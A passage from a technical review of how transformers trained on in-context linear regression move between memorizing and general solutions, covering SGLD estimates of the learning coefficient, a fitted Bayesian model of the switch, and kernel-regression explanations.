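| Step size $\epsilon$ | 0.00005 | the loss does not level off and the estimate is too low | the chain becomes unstable and the estimate can explode |
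| Localization $\gamma$ | 0.01 | the chain can drift to a better solution, even making the estimate negative | the pull towards $w^*$ drowns out the effect of the loss |

They chose $\epsilon$ and $n\beta$ by trying a grid of values on a few runs and looking for a range in which the estimate did not depend on the step size. Within that range they took the largest $n\beta$, to get as close as possible to the theoretical value $n/\log n$. Their $n\beta$ was still far below that value, which is about 8 million when $n$ is the 154 million training sequences. Hoogland and colleagues, who also sample at a higher temperature than the theoretical one, explain that a large $n\beta$ requires very small steps. The gradient then overwhelms the noise, and the sampler needs larger batches and longer chains.

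At $n\beta=30$, each unit of the estimate corresponds to a rise of $1/30$ in squared error. An estimate of 10 would mean that the sampled networks have a loss 0.33 above the trained network's, more than twice the noise variance of 0.125. The log-likelihood of a whole sequence differs from this squared error by a factor of 64, so the data have only about half the influence that a single sequence would have in ordinary Bayesian inference. The sampler therefore explores a much wider region than the one in the theory, where the coefficient describes the loss very close to the minimum.

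The length of the chains also affects the estimate. The localization term removes only one four-millionth of a weight's displacement per step, or about 0.1% over the whole chain. A direction in which the loss rises as $a w^2$ should contribute $1/2$ to the coefficient for any positive $a$. With the settings of Carroll and colleagues, its calculated contribution is 0.50 for $a=1$, 0.31 for $a=0.1$ and 0.05 for $a=0.01$, because the weights have too little time to spread along shallow directions. The estimate therefore mostly reflects directions in which the loss rises steeply.

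The absolute values of these estimates are hard to interpret because they depend on the sampler settings. In the small modular-addition networks of Cullen and colleagues, changing only the localization strength $\gamma$ changed the estimate for the same trained network log-linearly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticizes the localization term as "ad-hoc" and proposes measuring the volume around a solution more directly, from a small number of samples. When the true coefficients are unknown, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical sampler settings. Carroll and colleagues do this, although settings that suit one network may not suit another.

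### Tests against known coefficients

The best evidence for the method comes from *deep linear networks*, which multiply their input by several matrices in sequence. These matrices are equivalent to a single matrix, which many combinations of weights can produce, and mathematicians have derived an exact formula for the network's learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million weights each. The estimates closely matched the exact values, even for solutions found by gradient descent rather than chosen by the experimenters.

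*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compares SGLD with a slower sampler that corrects its own numerical errors. The two gave similar estimates on data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

No one has yet proved that SGLD samples correctly in networks with many flat directions. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and that even deep linear networks exceed it. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks and found that a version of SGLD that rescales the step for each weight made it easiest to recover all the local information they needed. Carroll and colleagues used SGLD without this rescaling.

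The transformer chains were also much shorter, at 4,000 steps, than those in the main validation experiments. Lau and colleagues ran 10,000 to 50,000 steps on deep linear networks and kept only the last tenth. The success of those experiments makes the method credible, but does not show that 4,000 steps are enough for a transformer with attention layers and 2.65 million weights.

### Loss and complexity as the number of tasks grows

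Carroll and colleagues first compared the losses of the two ideal predictors on each list of training tasks. As expected, the advantage of dMMSE shrinks as $M$ increases. With one task, dMMSE uses the correct vector from the start, so its loss is just the label noise. Ridge must estimate the vector from the examples, and for a task vector of typical length its extra squared error averages at least $(8+7+\dots+1)/16=2.25$ over the 16 positions. The trained transformers had losses close to those of the predictors they resembled, on both sides of the task-diversity threshold.

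The learning coefficient had to be estimated from trained transformers, since the formulas for dMMSE and ridge have no weights to perturb. The estimates for the memorizing solution came from networks that ended training near dMMSE, and the ridge level came from the network trained on unlimited tasks. For small $M$, the memorizing networks were simpler than ridge. Their estimated coefficient rose with $M$ and crossed the ridge level around the value of $M$ where transience begins. Estimates for networks trained on many tasks settled at the ridge level. Three smaller architectures gave qualitatively similar results.

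This crossing is the strongest evidence for the Bayesian explanation, because the loss curves alone do not imply it. A network could have moved from ridge to dMMSE even if dMMSE had been the simpler solution throughout, and that result would have contradicted the explanation.

The agreement is weaker above $M=32$, where the estimates for memorizing networks stop rising. Carroll and colleagues had expected them to keep rising. A list of 128 tasks contains 1,024 numbers, compared with 256 for a list of 32, so it should constrain more of the weights. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the trained networks may not fully approximate dMMSE.

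The sampler could also cause some of the flattening. An error in one stored task affects only the sequences from that task, which make up $1/M$ of the data, so it raises the average loss less as $M$ grows. Short chains underestimate the contribution of such shallow directions. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves a related result. If two data distributions give a model nearly the same gradients, SGLD chains with the same random noise stay close together with high probability. Their estimates could therefore miss the difference between the distributions.

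Alternatively, the plateau may be real, with later tasks adding little complexity, as the slow growth of the critical times suggested. The switch to dMMSE would still come later for longer lists, since its advantage in loss keeps shrinking. The measurements do not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Convergence and the ridge baseline

Carroll and colleagues checked 25 networks and checkpoints for signs that sampling had stopped too early. They compared the mean loss over the first 10% of post-burn-in steps with the mean over the last 50%. The difference was below 1% of the overall mean in 16 cases and below 2% in 22. The Geweke diagnostic, a standard statistical test, indicated that most chains were far from converged, but Carroll and colleagues judged it too sensitive to tiny trends.

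The method failed most clearly on fully trained networks that had seen few tasks, where the loss was still rising during sampling. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow rise can indicate a substantial underestimate. If the estimates for small $M$ are too low, the learning coefficient rises less steeply with $M$ than reported, and the memorizing solution's coefficient may exceed ridge's at a smaller $M$. Longer chains for these networks would show whether the estimates are too low.

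Another difficulty is that the ridge level comes from a single network trained on unlimited tasks, while the log-odds formula compares both solutions under the loss for the same $M$ tasks. The coefficient depends on the data distribution, so its value for ridge may vary with $M$. Elliott and colleagues note that models trained with different settings can be compared directly under a fixed loss function, provided each model is near a local minimum of that loss. This condition is hard to meet here because a memorizing network is not at a minimum of the loss on new tasks, and a ridge network may not be at a minimum of the loss on a short list of tasks.

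No training run above the threshold reaches the memorizing solution, so its learning coefficient cannot be measured there. The low estimates at large $M$ come from networks that implement ridge, so they are not evidence for or against the large complexity gap that the theory predicts at those values. The plateau also makes it risky to extrapolate from smaller $M$.

### Estimates during training

Carroll and colleagues also estimated the coefficient at checkpoints throughout training. Interpreting the resulting curves requires knowing how the coefficient changes in a network that has no list of tasks to memorize. Hoogland and colleagues had followed such a network, a smaller transformer with about 50,000 weights trained on unlimited tasks.

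The estimated learning coefficient rose between steps 1,000 and 40,000, as the network went from predicting roughly zero to using the examples. The estimate fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000. During that period, the network's predictions kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final normalization layer, which rescales the network's internal signals, went to zero, so the output came to depend on only a few internal dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this *collapse* explains part of the fall in the estimate, because changes to many other weights no longer affected the output. Five training runs with different random seeds showed the same stages.

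Carroll and colleagues' networks followed a broadly similar course. Except at very small $M$, the estimate levelled off early, perhaps while the network was making predictions that ignored the context. In separate networks trained on finite task lists, Hoogland and colleagues found that such early predictions were closer to those of the average training task than to zero. Carroll and colleagues' estimate fell late in training for every $M$, including unlimited tasks, so a late fall is not evidence that a network has switched between ridge and dMMSE.

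The estimates for networks with intermediate $M$ differ from those for the network with unlimited tasks. For some values at the lower end of this range, the estimate spikes around the critical time, as the theory predicts when a network leaves a simple solution for a more complex one. For larger $M$ within the range, the spikes are weaker or absent. The estimates still tend to stay above those of the unlimited-task network and end higher, but they don't clearly jump when the network moves away from ridge.

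Carroll and colleagues note that in these runs the critical time falls close to or within the general decline, so the decline may hide an increase due to memorization. This is plausible, but the theory still lacks direct evidence of rising complexity in the runs that come closest to ridge.

### Estimates away from a minimum

The learning coefficient is defined at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. SGLD can then move downhill and find weights with lower loss than the starting point. In the example that Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, gives, the loss is a straight slope with gradient $g$. Once sampling has reached equilibrium, the estimate is

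$$-\frac{(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma},$$

which is negative and depends on the localization strength. With the settings of Carroll and colleagues, this comes to $-90{,}000\lVert g\rVert^2$. A chain of 4,000 steps gets nowhere near that equilibrium, and by its last step the value is only about $-90\lVert g\rVert^2$. Short chains therefore limit this error, even though they also miss shallow directions.

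Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when they used sufficiently strong localization, but they regard why this works as an open theoretical problem. Cai prefers to treat these values as responses at a particular scale rather than as learning coefficients. Checkpoints can still be compared on that reading, but a change in the estimate may reflect the slope of the loss as well as the complexity of a solution. The slope lowers the estimate, so it is unlikely to explain the spikes near the critical time on its own.

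Cai instead estimates complexity from the variance of the loss across samples, which does not require a loss at the starting point. However, random differences between batches add to the variance and introduce another source of error. In one experiment with five small image classifiers, the uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100. After Cai subtracted the batch noise, the estimates reached a low point in mid-training and then rose. The average used by Carroll and colleagues does not accumulate noise in this way, but the change in Cai's results is a reason to check the shape of any such curve with more than one estimator.

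### Which solutions govern development?

The main analysis of Carroll and colleagues assumes that the solutions at the end of training also determine the path towards them. The timing of the estimates makes this doubtful. With 64 tasks, the network turns away from ridge at step 9,200, but its final complexity is estimated at step 150,000. The ridge level also comes from the end of a run, that of another network. By then, both networks have gone through the late fall in the learning coefficient, which may not have been the same size in each.

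The learning coefficient depends on a network's weights and not just its predictions, so networks that make similar predictions can differ in complexity. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates led to lower coefficients in image classifiers that had all reached nearly zero training loss. Carroll and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule in all their main runs, so it does not bias their comparison across $M$. But a network that has just reached the ridge solution could still have a quite different coefficient from one that has trained there for another 100,000 steps.

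If training is instead guided by cruder intermediate solutions, early versions of ridge and dMMSE would compete around the critical time, and later changes, including the collapse, would produce the final solutions. The spikes at some values of $M$ fit this account well. They would mark a move from a simple early form of ridge to a more complex early form of dMMSE. The absence of spikes at larger $M$ counts against the account, unless the collapse hides them.

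Cai's objection applies to estimates taken as the network passes through these early solutions. The collapse may also make later changes harder, which Carroll and colleagues consider as one reason why transience ends. They propose studying how to prevent the collapse, so that researchers can follow the change in complexity without a simultaneous decline in every network.

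## A Bayesian model fitted to transformer predictions

Carroll and colleagues use the trade-off between loss and complexity only to explain the order of events. Wurgaft and colleagues turn a similar trade-off into a formula that predicts how far a network has moved from ridge to dMMSE at any training step and for any number of tasks $M$. Their approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains a learner's behaviour as the best adaptation its limited resources allow.

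The formula was applied to three problems. The first is linear regression. In the second, called Balls & Urns, each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the network predicts the next ball from the earlier draws. In the third, a classification problem, the network labels a noisy item. Each problem has a memorizing predictor, which uses the list of training tasks, and a general one, which uses only the distribution those tasks came from.

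### A weighted average with posterior weights

For a context $S$ in the regression problem, the model of the transformer's output is

$$\hat f(S)=p\,f_{\text{dMMSE}}(S)+(1-p)\,f_{\text{ridge}}(S).$$

The weight $p$ is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor after $t$ training steps on $M$ tasks. It is the same for every sequence and position. If $\eta$ is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, then $p=1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, which rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as $\eta$ increases.

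By Bayes' rule, the log-posterior of a predictor $Q$ is its log-likelihood on the training data plus its log-prior, up to a constant that both predictors share. Wurgaft and colleagues make one assumption about the log-likelihood and one about the log-prior.

The prior penalizes complexity by giving each predictor $Q$ a probability proportional to $2^{-C(Q)^\beta}$, where $C(Q)$ is the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. With $\beta=1$, every additional bit halves the prior probability. The free parameter $\beta$ allows for the difference between a program's length and the difficulty of implementing it in a transformer. If $\beta$ is below 1, the penalty grows more slowly than the program's length.

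The likelihood term depends on how much the network learns from its data. An ideal Bayesian learner would make full use of every sequence, and gradient descent does not. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore replace the number of steps with a smaller effective number, $n_{\text{eff}}$, which they derive from the power law that training losses often follow:

$$L(t)\approx L_\infty+\frac{A}{t^{\alpha}}.$$

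Here $L_\infty$ is the final loss, $A$ sets the size of the initial excess, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the excess shrinks. Adding up the excess over all steps so far gives, for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\frac{A}{s^{\alpha}}\approx\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,t^{1-\alpha}.$$

They divide this total by the predictor's average loss, which represents what an ideal learner would gain in one step, and collect the constants in $\gamma$. This gives $n_{\text{eff}}=\gamma t^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, quadrupling the number of steps only doubles the evidence.

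Subtracting the log-posterior of ridge from that of dMMSE gives the central equation:

$$\eta(t,M)=\gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M)-\Delta C(M).$$

The loss gap $\Delta L(M)$ is the average loss of ridge on the training tasks minus that of dMMSE. The complexity gap is $\Delta C(M)=\log 2\,\big[C(\text{dMMSE})^\beta-C(\text{ridge})^\beta\big]$. At the start of training, only the complexity gap matters, and it favours ridge when there are many training tasks. The loss term then grows until it outweighs the complexity gap.

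The derivation of $n_{\text{eff}}$ is loose. The sum in it is the area between the loss curve and its floor, not the amount the loss has fallen. Over a long run, a larger $\alpha$ makes this area smaller, which oddly implies that a network whose loss falls faster gathers less evidence. The constant $\gamma$ also contains the average loss of a predictor, although that loss differs between the two predictors and changes with $M$. The power law $t^{1-\alpha}$ is better treated as an assumption to test than as a consequence of known scaling laws.

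### Complexity as compressed file size

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate an upper bound with file compression. For each predictor, they take the Python source code, without comments or unnecessary spaces, and the arrays it needs to run, which for dMMSE contain the full list of training tasks. They store each array as differences between successive entries, compress the combined code and arrays with each of four standard programs, and keep the smallest result.

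Random Gaussian vectors hardly compress, so the size of the dMMSE bundle should grow almost in proportion to $M$. At 32 bits per number, 128 tasks in eight dimensions take up about 33,000 bits. With $\beta=1$, the prior odds against dMMSE would be around $2^{33{,}000}$ to one, which no realistic amount of training would overcome. Setting $\beta=0.5$ reduces the effective size of the task list to only about 180 bits.

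A few early positions contribute most of the loss gap, so a plain average converges slowly. To estimate the gap, Wurgaft and colleagues instead split the losses into groups, average each group and take the median of these averages.

### How well the formula fits

The regression networks are small transformers with 64-dimensional embeddings and one attention head per layer. They train for 100,000 steps at a learning rate that stays constant after a short warm-up. The noise variance is $D/256$, or about 0.03 in eight dimensions, much lower than in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. One map of behaviour covers many checkpoints from 11 training runs, with $M$ from 4 to 4,096. For each map, Wurgaft and colleagues chose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to minimize the difference between the formula's predictions and the transformer's on 80% of the combinations of step and $M$. They held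 out the other 20%.

They repeated this for 72 maps with different context lengths, dimensions and network widths. The fit was close on both the fitted and the held-out combinations.

| Problem | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation of $p$ with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | mean $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Balls & Urns | mean rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | mean agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |

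$R^2$ is the share of the variance in the network's predictions that the formula accounts for. Even a wrong formula would have a high $R^2$, because ridge and dMMSE agree once the context is long. For example, if $D=8$, $K=32$ and dMMSE identifies the task from the first example, ridge differs from dMMSE by a mean square of about $(7+6+\dots+1)/32\approx 0.9$, while the predictions have a variance of about 8. A formula that always predicted ridge would then reach an $R^2$ of about 0.89 on a network that memorized perfectly.

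The right-hand column is more informative. Relative distance, introduced earlier, runs from 0 at the general predictor to 1 at the memorizing one. If a network's output were an exact weighted average of the two, its relative distance would equal $p$. The fitting procedure did not use relative distance, so its close agreement with $p$ shows that the formula places networks correctly between the two predictors. The agreement is not independent evidence, however, because both numbers come from the same network outputs.

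The held-out combinations are a modest test for a similar reason. They belong to the same grid as the fitted ones, so a held-out checkpoint can lie between two fitted checkpoints of the same run. Success there shows that the formula interpolates well, but it is weaker evidence that the formula would hold for runs that are much longer or have many more tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that removing any one of the parameters made the fit worse. Without $\beta$, the penalty on complexity is much too steep. Without $\alpha$, evidence accumulates in proportion to $t$, and the predicted shift to memorization is much too fast. These ablations rule out the simpler versions of the formula, but another formula with three parameters might fit just as well.

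### The halfway time

The predicted time of the shift is the step at which the two predictors have equal posterior probability, so that $p=0.5$. Setting $\eta=0$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{1/2}(M)=\left[\frac{\Delta C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

This halfway time is later than the critical time, when the network has only begun to turn away from ridge.

As an illustration with made-up values, let $\Delta C=20$, $\gamma\Delta L=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. The ratio in the brackets is then 200, and squaring it gives a halfway time of 40,000 steps. The weight on dMMSE is about 0.00005 at 10,000 steps. It reaches 10% at about 31,700 steps and 90% at about 49,300, so most of the change happens in a small part of the run.

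If the loss gap is half as large, the ratio doubles to 400 and the halfway time quadruples to 160,000 steps. The exponent $1/(1-\alpha)$ magnifies any change in the ratio, so the size of this effect depends on $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Exponent | Effect of halving $\Delta L$ | Effect of also doubling $\Delta C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 times later | 4 times later |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times later | 16 times later |
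| 0.75 | 4 | 16 times later | 256 times later |

Increasing the number of tasks, $M$, changes both gaps in ways that delay the shift, so under the formula a moderate increase can cause a very long delay. The halfway time goes to infinity as $\Delta L$ approaches zero, and Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that a network trained on enough tasks could keep the general solution however long it trains.

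The same magnification makes the prediction sensitive to small errors in $\alpha$. In the example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.55 with everything else unchanged moves the halfway time from 40,000 steps to about 130,000. When $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted together, an error in one can offset an error in the other within the range of the data, but the effect of an error in $\alpha$ grows with distance outside that range.

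### Three predictions tested on urns

Wurgaft and colleagues derived three more predictions from the formula and tested them mainly on Balls & Urns, with eight ball types and sequences of 128 draws.

According to the formula, relative distance should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against $t^{1-\alpha}$ for a fixed $M$, and it did. The value of $\alpha$ came from the main fit, but each run was given its own curve with a free height, steepness and midpoint, so this confirms the general shape more than the exact formula. The predicted curve ends at 1, which represents complete memorization, but networks trained with a constant learning rate often levelled off before reaching 1.

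They suspected that the constant learning rate was responsible, by analogy with sampling methods that find the best solution only if the temperature falls slowly enough. Lowering the rate during training brought some runs closer to the predicted curve in both the regression and urn tasks, but the effect was unreliable. In regression, it appeared with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000, and in longer urn runs the early plateau returned. The formula does not account for this sensitivity.

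The formula also implies that behaviour should change rapidly near the boundary between the two solutions. The paper tests this by calculating the second derivative of relative distance, which measures how sharply a curve bends, and finds the largest values near the boundary. However, the calculation uses fitted S-curves, and any S-curve bends most sharply shortly before and after its midpoint. The test therefore shows that the bends are in about the right place, but the sharp bends are partly a product of the fitting.

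The third prediction, that the halfway time grows faster than linearly with $M$, is the most demanding of the three to test because it requires very long runs. Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, 2 million steps with 256 and 10 million with 512, lowering the learning rate throughout. The halfway times grew faster than linearly and followed the predicted curve, except for the last two, which came later than predicted. They attribute this delay to the learning-rate schedule, whose benefit seems to wear off in long runs. The formula also had to extrapolate furthest for those two points.

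The halfway time does not have to grow faster than linearly with $M$. If the complexity gap grows as $M^a$ and the loss gap shrinks as $M^{-b}$ over some range, the halfway time is proportional to $M^{(a+b)/(1-\alpha)}$, which grows faster than linearly only if $a+b$ exceeds $1-\alpha$. The result could therefore differ for another problem or network. In regression, the step at which networks begin to turn away from ridge grew more slowly than $M$, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.84 in the two studies described earlier. These exponents do not contradict the urn result, because they describe the start of the turn rather than its midpoint, but the urn runs do not show that growth is faster than linear in regression.

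The unit of measurement matters too. For the urn problem, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives a period of general behaviour that grows linearly with the number of urns, but measures it in training set size rather than steps.

### Wider networks memorize more

Widening the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately between the attention layers, made networks memorize at larger values of $M$. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' earlier finding that capacity raises the task-diversity threshold. In the fits, wider networks have a smaller $\beta$, so the penalty for a long list of tasks is smaller. Wurgaft and colleagues report that $\beta$ decays exponentially with width, but they list only three widths (32, 256 and 512 units), and many other decreasing curves would pass close to three points.

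The formula did not predict the effect in advance, since they fitted $\beta$ again for each width, but it does trace the effect to one parameter, which is useful. If the relation between $\beta$ and width held for other sizes, one could fit the formula to small networks and predict when a larger one would start to memorize. That would be a much harder test than any of those above.

### Relation to the learning coefficient

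The formula resembles the log-odds that Carroll and colleagues took from Watanabe's theory, but its sign is reversed because it gives the odds for dMMSE. The two accounts differ in almost every component.

| | Learning-coefficient account | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| What has a posterior probability | regions of weight space | two fixed predictors |
| Evidence for dMMSE | $n\,\Delta L$ | $\gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L$ |
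| Penalty on complexity | $\Delta\lambda\,\log n$, grows with data | $\Delta C$, constant during training |
| Measure of complexity | loss increase when weights change | compressed size of code and tasks |
| Use of the formula | order of events | position and timing, after a fit |

The penalty is constant in the fitted model because Wurgaft and colleagues derive it using only weights that implement a predictor exactly, all of which have the same likelihood. Watanabe's theory also includes weights that implement the predictor only approximately. The volume of these weights shrinks as $n$ grows, which produces the $\log n$ term.

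Watanabe's leading terms predict a switch that comes much too early. The free parameters $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ also let the fitted model avoid this error, but its match with training times therefore depends on fitted values that nobody has derived from how gradient descent works.

Measurements could in principle distinguish between the two accounts. Halving the loss gap slightly more than doubles the number of samples at the crossover in the learning-coefficient account, but quadruples the halfway time in the Bayesian model with $\alpha=0.5$. Testing this would require changing the loss gap without changing the complexity of the list, for example by adding positions late in the sequence, where the predictors agree, to dilute the average gap. It would also require a way to convert steps into samples.

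In both accounts, a more complex solution is favored only if its better predictions outweigh its added complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) applies this idea to feature choice and data set size. In one of its experiments, a network relied most on a robust feature, the digit itself, at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, it switched to a more complex and more predictive solution that didn't rely on the digit. Limiting the data can therefore keep a learner on the simpler solution, much as stopping training early keeps a regression network near ridge.

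### What the fitted model leaves unexplained

Turnbull and Simon contrast their theory with accounts that combine the two predictors linearly, and point out that theirs involves no curve fitting on training trajectories. Cagnetta and Christensen call the framework "phenomenological" because it assumes both the scaling law and the preference for simplicity. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the predictive power of their abstraction supports it. They compare it with an earlier method by Park and colleagues, which fits a separate weight for each combination of step and $M$, more than 900 in many of their maps. Using three parameters instead of 900 is a good answer to the charge of overfitting, but the objection to fitting remains, because the parameters are unknown until someone has trained networks of the same kind, and the formula doesn't explain their values.

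The model also includes only two predictors from the outset. Early in training a network resembles neither, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply the formula only once a weighted average of the two describes the network reasonably well. Applied earlier, the formula would imply that an untrained network already performs ridge regression. They argue that alternatives, such as always predicting the mean, become poor descriptions very quickly, and that more predictors could be added for problems that need them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes such a problem, which uses Markov chains and needs four predictors.

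This reply is reasonable for the later part of training, when the shift to dMMSE happens, but it doesn't address the approach to ridge. The model explains the choice between ridge and dMMSE once both are available. Because it allows only those two options, it doesn't explain why networks arrive at ridge, which is optimal for the Gaussian, rather than at one of the many other simple predictors that do worse than dMMSE on the training tasks.

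Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model only to sequences from the training tasks, and they name new tasks as an important next step. The fixed weight $p$ may fail on new tasks, because a full Bayesian average would also update the weight within each sequence, moving towards ridge when no training task fits the examples. Results from Aswadi and colleagues suggest that behaviour on new tasks can be more complicated. They let a trained network extend a prompt with labels sampled from its own predictions, fitted a regression vector to the completed sequence, and repeated this many times to estimate the network's posterior over tasks. With $M=8$, the estimate matched the memorizing posterior on a prompt from a training task, but on a prompt from a new task it matched neither the memorizing posterior nor the general one. They could not tell whether the network really departs from both or their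 method fails on such prompts.

The measure of complexity is probably the weakest part of the model. It excludes the software library that the predictors use, so solving a system of equations takes only a few characters of code, whereas a transformer has to build the same operation from attention layers. The estimate may therefore greatly understate how complex ridge is for a transformer. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) also points out that every predictor corresponds to some description-length function and so has some simplicity bias. A preference for simplicity is meaningful only relative to a particular way of describing solutions, and Python code with standard compression is one of many.

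The problem appeared in the classification task, where networks in three conditions with 16-dimensional items memorized short lists even though memorizing gave almost no advantage in loss. This suggests that storing a few items is easier for a transformer than copying a label from the context, but the programs for these two strategies compress to about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the general predictor by five in these conditions. This improved the fit, but the Bayesian model still gave memorization too little weight for some short lists.

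They call the simple link between program length and implementation complexity in a transformer a "crucial limitation" and propose replacing it with a measure that depends on the architecture, such as the learning coefficient. That would combine the two accounts, but the learning coefficient can only be estimated for weights that training has found. Compression can be used to estimate the complexity of dMMSE at any $M$, including values at which no network has reached that solution.

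## Solvable models of in-context regression

The fitted Bayesian model assumes that transformers approach ridge, and Turnbull and Simon use kernel regression, which has fixed features, to explain why they do. They argue that ridge is roughly the simplest part of dMMSE. If so, a model that learns the simple parts of its target first will pass near ridge on its way to memorizing the training tasks, even though nothing in the model favours predictors that work on new tasks.

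### Kernel regression and its eigenfunctions

A *kernel* is a function $h(S,S')$ that measures the similarity of two inputs. Here each input $S$ is a whole context, with $K-1$ complete examples followed by the query $x_K$. After training on contexts $S^1,\dots,S^n$, kernel regression predicts

$$f(S)=\sum_{a=1}^{n}\alpha_a\,h(S,S^a),$$

so the training contexts that most resemble $S$ tend to have the most influence. The numbers $\alpha_a$ come from a system of linear equations that fits the training labels, with an optional penalty $\delta$ on complicated fits. This penalty has nothing to do with ridge regression on the examples inside a context.

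*Eigenfunctions* split the target into parts that the method learns at different speeds. An eigenfunction $\phi_i$ is a function of the context that the kernel reproduces up to a factor $\rho_i$, its eigenvalue:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[h(S,S')\,\phi_i(S')\big]=\rho_i\,\phi_i(S).$$

If the target function is $\sum_i v_i\phi_i$, the regression learns on average about $\sum_i \frac{\rho_i}{\rho_i+\zeta}v_i\phi_i$ from $n$ samples. The number $\zeta$ solves

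$$\sum_i\frac{\rho_i}{\rho_i+\zeta}+\frac{\delta}{\zeta}=n.$$

Without the penalty, the learned fractions of all the components add up to the number of samples, $n$. Suppose 10 components have eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 have eigenvalue 0.001. With 10 samples, the regression learns 73% of each large component and 0.3% of each small one. With 100 samples, it learns 99% and 9%. It takes about 510 samples to learn 50% of each small component.

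Gradient descent follows the same order over time. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solve the training dynamics of another model that is linear in its weights. The distance to the final solution along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\rho$ shrinks as $e^{-\rho t}$, so directions with large eigenvalues converge first.

Because dMMSE minimizes the expected training loss, kernel regression would converge to it with unlimited data. With less data, it learns the components of dMMSE that have the largest eigenvalues. To find these components, Turnbull and Simon consider kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two contexts, viewed as vectors, and the angle between them. Common kernels, including the Gaussian kernel, have this property. Their eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in the entries of the context, and the eigenvalues fall as the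 degree rises. There is no general proof of this for the regression problem, but for each of four kernels, the predicted eigenfunctions closely matched those computed numerically from 25,600 contexts.

### From the average task to the individual tasks

If every number in a context changes sign, the likelihood of each task stays the same and the dMMSE prediction changes sign. Terms of even degree do not change sign, so dMMSE contains only terms of odd degree.

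The useful degree-one term is the query multiplied by a fixed vector. In the first phase of learning, the model therefore predicts with the average training task $\bar w$ in every context, regardless of the examples.

The main degree-three term multiplies a label, an input and the query. Once the model has learned it, the estimated task is approximately

$$\hat w=\bar w+\frac{1}{K+D}\Big(\sum_{j<K}y_jx_j-(K-1)\,\bar w\Big).$$

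This version of the formula ignores label noise and assumes that the tasks vary equally in all directions. Each product $y_jx_j$ equals $x_jx_j^\top w$ plus noise and averages to the true task $w$, so the sum is an estimate of $(K-1)w$. Ridge regression multiplies the same sum, $X^\top y$, by $(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$. When examples far outnumber dimensions, $X^\top X$ is close to $(K-1)I$ and the two estimates nearly agree. The formula does not include the individual training tasks, so it also works on new tasks.

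In the third phase, the model learns terms of degree five and above, which contain products of several labels. These terms make the estimate a nonlinear function of the true task and shift the estimate towards the tasks on the list.

A one-dimensional list with the tasks 1 and −1 shows how this pull arises. With $s=\sum_{j<K}y_jx_j$, the dMMSE formula simplifies to

$$\hat w^{\text{dMMSE}}=\tanh(s/\sigma^2),$$

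which is close to 1 or −1 unless $s$ is small. The straight line in $s$ that best fits the training tasks is $s/(K+1+\sigma^2)$. Take 15 examples, a noise variance of 0.25 and a new task with slope 0.6, so that $s$ is about 9. The line gives 0.52, ridge gives 0.59 and dMMSE gives 1.00. No straight line through zero can send both 1 and 0.6 to 1, so the model has to learn higher powers of $s$ before it can memorize.

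### Cumulants and the truncation argument

The higher-degree terms depend on the shape of the task list, which Turnbull and Simon describe by its *cumulants*. These are the derivatives at $t=0$ of the function

$$g(t)=\log\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{t^\top w_i}\right).$$

The first derivatives give the mean of the list, and the second derivatives give its covariance. The third cumulant measures skewness, and the fourth measures kurtosis, which is how much the fourth moment exceeds that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. For one-dimensional tasks with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is $\mathbb{E}[w^4]-3\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]^2$, which equals −2 for the list containing 1 and −1.

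A Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ has the cumulant generating function $g(t)=m^\top t+\frac12t^\top\Sigma t$, which is quadratic, so every cumulant beyond the second is zero. A finite list of $M$ tasks drawn from a Gaussian still has some skewness and excess kurtosis by chance. The entries of these cumulants shrink roughly as $M^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves them.

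Now suppose we set all cumulants of the list beyond the second to zero. This replaces the list with a Gaussian that has the same mean $\bar w$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$, and the posterior mean becomes

$$\hat w=\big(X^\top X+\sigma^2\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big)^{-1}\big(X^\top y+\sigma^2\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bar w\big).$$

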